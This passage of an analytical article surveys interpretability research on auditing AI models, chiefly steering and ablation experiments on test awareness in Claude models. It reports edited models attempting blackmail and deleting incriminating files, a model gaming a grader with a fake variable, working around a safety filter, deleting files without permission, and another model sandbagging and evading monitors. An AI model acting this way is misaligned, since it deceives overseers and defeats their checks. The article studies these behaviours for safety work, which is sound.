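Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that training a finished model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its representations. An auditor with access to the earlier version can look for that change by comparing the two models. A behaviour that arose in ordinary training may be spread across many components, and the auditor has no otherwise identical model without it to compare against.

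Models can also leak their training data. When the auditor sampled varied texts from models trained on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, it identified the behaviour in 86.6% of runs without the confession penalty and 82.6% with it. The auditor may have recovered the documents rather than discovered how the model works, and a flaw that a company produces by accident comes with no such documents. For models trained with the penalty on conversations instead of documents, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

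In one respect, though, the planted behaviours are harder to find than accidental ones, because the researchers trained the models to deny them. If a payment model ignores its limit by accident, the first over-limit invoice may expose the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, so the 22.2% can't be treated as a lower or upper bound for released models.

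### Suppressing the signal for "this is a test"

Nobody knows the answer in advance for a released model. Anthropic has put much of its effort into *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because that recognition could invalidate every other result. Let e be true when the payment model represents its situation as a test, and suppose the model pays if t ∧ (¬r ∨ ¬e). In any test it recognises, this model obeys the limit as A does, and erasing r has the same effect on both. But if a researcher sets e to false on an over-limit invoice, this model pays and A still refuses.

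Such an edit was worth trying on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception came partly from recognising the tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes steering against 14 directions that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

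The tests gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by destroying evidence against itself. The table shows how often it misbehaved, with Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, for comparison.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested | Misbehaves, no edit | Misbehaves, signal suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
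| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the first test, steering against ten random autoencoder features produced no misbehaviour, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the rise. This control used the same steering size as the ten chosen features, so it is weaker for the four paired-prompt directions, whose sizes varied. The 8–9% is the highest result among the 14 directions, and most of the others gave between 0% and 5%.

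In one edited run, the model made tool calls that deleted incriminating files. The unedited model had refused in the same scenario and hadn't mentioned a test, so recognizing a test may influence a model's actions even when the model doesn't mention it. Anthropic adds that the edited model didn't reason about the deletion, so the edit may only have weakened its reasoning. In another edited run, the model trained a system on private user data while writing that this violated the policy, so the rule it stated no longer determined its action.

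Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and the evidence supports this for some scenarios. The 8% misbehaviour rate is not an estimate for real use, because the scenarios are extreme and the edit creates a state that may never occur naturally. The 91% of cases where the model behaved well also don't prove that it would do so without recognising the test, since suppressing one direction may leave other signs of recognition in place.

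### Words the model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a different way of finding the signal. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores, ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say each word, now or later. They call this the *Jacobian lens*. It assigns one direction to each word.

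The researchers applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed the words *leverage*, *threat*, *fake* and *fictional*. They then ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments that suggest an artificial situation. Over 30 runs on each of six prompts, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180 (7%).

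The reported comparison has only two conditions, with and without the ablation. A control that removed a similar number of unrelated words would have shown how much of the rise came from the disturbance itself. The system card partly provides such a control, since random features caused no misbehaviour by the same model on similar tests. In most ablated runs the model still refused, often writing that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation.

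A second experiment helps explain how a probe can detect a concept that has no effect on the model's output. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part made up of a few lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then prompted the model to think of a sport and name it, and replaced one part of the representation with the matching part for a different sport. Replacing the lens part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A probe trained on the whole activation could detect the sport from the remainder, which barely affects the model's answer.

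But a word's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model isn't using the concept. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of a story set in the past, it chose a word in the right tense, yet *past* never appeared in the lens. It appeared only when they asked when the events took place. Likewise, r might control a payment without *limit* or *exceeds* appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass these representations.

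Their training experiment comes closest to testing whether a norm controls behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as *ethical* and *honest* became more prominent in the lens. Ablating the directions for those words largely undid the improvement. This is evidence that the model represents this norm and uses it, but the experiment doesn't show whether the representation governs all of the model's actions.

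### Test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured how often the model recognises a test without saying so, using an *activation verbaliser*, which summarises activations in ordinary language. After removing scenarios that mentioned evaluation, it found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In real coding sessions inside the company, it found them in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%.

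We can put these percentages into Santos-Grueiro's formula. If we weight audits and real sessions equally, the awareness signal alone carries about 0.02 nats of information about whether the model is in an audit or a real session. The inputs must carry at least that much, so his bound would allow behaviour in audits to differ from behaviour in real use by 20 percentage points, but this doesn't show that it differs by that much.

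Anthropic also suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched in an early version of the model. Misbehaviour in the automated audits rose moderately, mainly because the model helped more with users' harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Suppressing control directions derived from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving or leaving, had smaller or insignificant effects. Even with the three directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier, unedited Claude models.

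Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than previous models. Every test of r in a recognisable test setting covers only the cases where e is true. For the payment agent, the verifier should therefore repeat the edits to r with e suppressed, rather than just suppress e once and count bad payments. If raising r makes the model refuse only when e is true, the limit controls payments only under observation.

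### Rule-breaking inside real coding sessions

Mythos Preview sometimes deleted files or changed databases without permission. To study this, Anthropic took real transcripts from internal coding sessions, cut each one just before the destructive action, and steered the model as it continued. Directions for calm moods, such as "peaceful", made destructive tool calls more common and deliberation less common. Directions for frustration, or for a "cautious" or "perfectionist" character, did the opposite. Unedited transcripts showed a matching pattern in the steps before a destructive call.

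This is good causal evidence about tool calls in realistic work, but it concerns whether the model stops to think, not whether a representation of "the user didn't authorise this" controls the deletion. A company could use it to make its payment agent more careful without knowing what happens to r once the agent starts thinking.

In another experiment, the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Steering *against* a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the search, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Steering *towards* the feature also reduced it, because the model refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden idea and disapproval of it. A verifier who steered at a single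 strength could find that a feature increases misbehaviour or reduces it, depending on the strength chosen, so copying activation values from real runs is safer.

The card also describes cases where Anthropic read the model's activations as it broke rules, but didn't edit them. In one, the model was told to complete a task without macros, but used them anyway and added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead an automated checker, although the model's output never mentioned one. Anthropic says it didn't test whether such hidden reasoning about graders affected what the model wrote. In another case, where the model deleted a test file, the verbaliser found reasoning about a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, while the sparse autoencoder found none. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser and suspects that the autoencoder was too small. That may be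 right, but neither tool can confirm the other because there is no known answer for this model to check them against.

A feature that fires reliably can still be hard to interpret. When a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, features for policy violation and secrecy were active as the model planned a way around the block. Yet the verbaliser described the model as regarding the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic infers that the features tracked the evasion, but not a judgement that evasion was wrong. This ambiguity bears on the later claim, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, that interpretability shows the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it performs them. Anthropic presents this as an indication of what the model represents. If the reading is correct, the model resembles either B or the model in which r raises the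 score for refusing by too little to change the action, and only an edit could tell which.

Anthropic ran the steering and suppression experiments on destructive actions and test awareness with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. It also reports in the card that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training, so the results may not hold for the released version.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

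OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of the model's behaviour and of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but no findings from its activations. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought, which is an argument for examining internals.

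OpenAI does use activations for a different purpose, detecting misuse. According to *Path to Astra*, it added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to catch attempts to use the model for cyberattacks. Google has similar misuse probes for Gemini. Such a classifier would be useful even on a model like B if software acted on its warning.

### How far the findings go

The table compares the main findings about released models with the five things a verifier has to show.

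| Finding | Present | Used | Not bypassed | Real actions over time | Untested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, test signal in the system card | yes | yes, in some scenarios | not tested | simulated tools, some multi-turn audits | no, the effect varied between tests |
| Sonnet 4.5, test words in the blackmail scenario | yes | yes | not tested | simulated emails | no, six prompts |
| Mythos Preview, mood and carefulness | yes | yes | not tested | real sessions, resumed just before the harm | no, earlier version |
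| Mythos Preview, hidden reasoning about graders | probably, but two tools disagree | not tested | not tested | real training tasks | no |

None of these representations is the rule the model was supposed to follow. The first two show that something other than the rule can decide whether a model behaves well, so a model can pass a test for the wrong reason. Showing that a payment limit controls payments would require the same kind of experiment on r, in the released version, with tool calls and whole tasks.

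### Nanda's case and the developers' case

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post written in a personal capacity, that current research, whether or not it looks inside models, won't produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. The methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. He doesn't think testing behaviour is any safer, because a sufficiently intelligent system can evade it. He therefore recommends combining interpretability with other methods.

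Planted behaviours only partly answer his point about ground truth, because nobody knows how closely they resemble natural ones. His point about absence is harder to answer. The lens missed a verb tense that the model was clearly using, and the internal tools in *AuditBench* missed a behaviour that their prompts didn't trigger, so a clean result from either would have been falsely reassuring.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas now they can only find each one by trial. He also expects better interpretability to allow models to be used in financial and safety-critical settings, where a few mistakes could be very harmful. The experiments in Anthropic's system cards support a more modest claim, that interpretability can reveal things that rerunning the same prompts would not. Sonnet 4.5 scored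 a perfect 0% on three behavioural tests, but a simple edit showed that two of those scores depended partly on the model recognising the test.

Nanda (2025) accepts this kind of evidence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he uses the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods, to explain why his team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to tasks where it can measure success. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes because they work. The two sides therefore largely agree about using interpretability as a layer, but disagree about whether it could ever support a guarantee.

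How much protection a layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal monitor each miss 10% of forbidden payments. Only 1% get past both if their errors are independent, but 10% do if both miss the same payments. Evaluation awareness could cause shared failures, because researchers usually calibrate a monitor on test prompts, where e may be true. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A program that adds up the payments for each request and blocks any total above $500 doesn't share these weaknesses, because it doesn't use the model's view of its situation.
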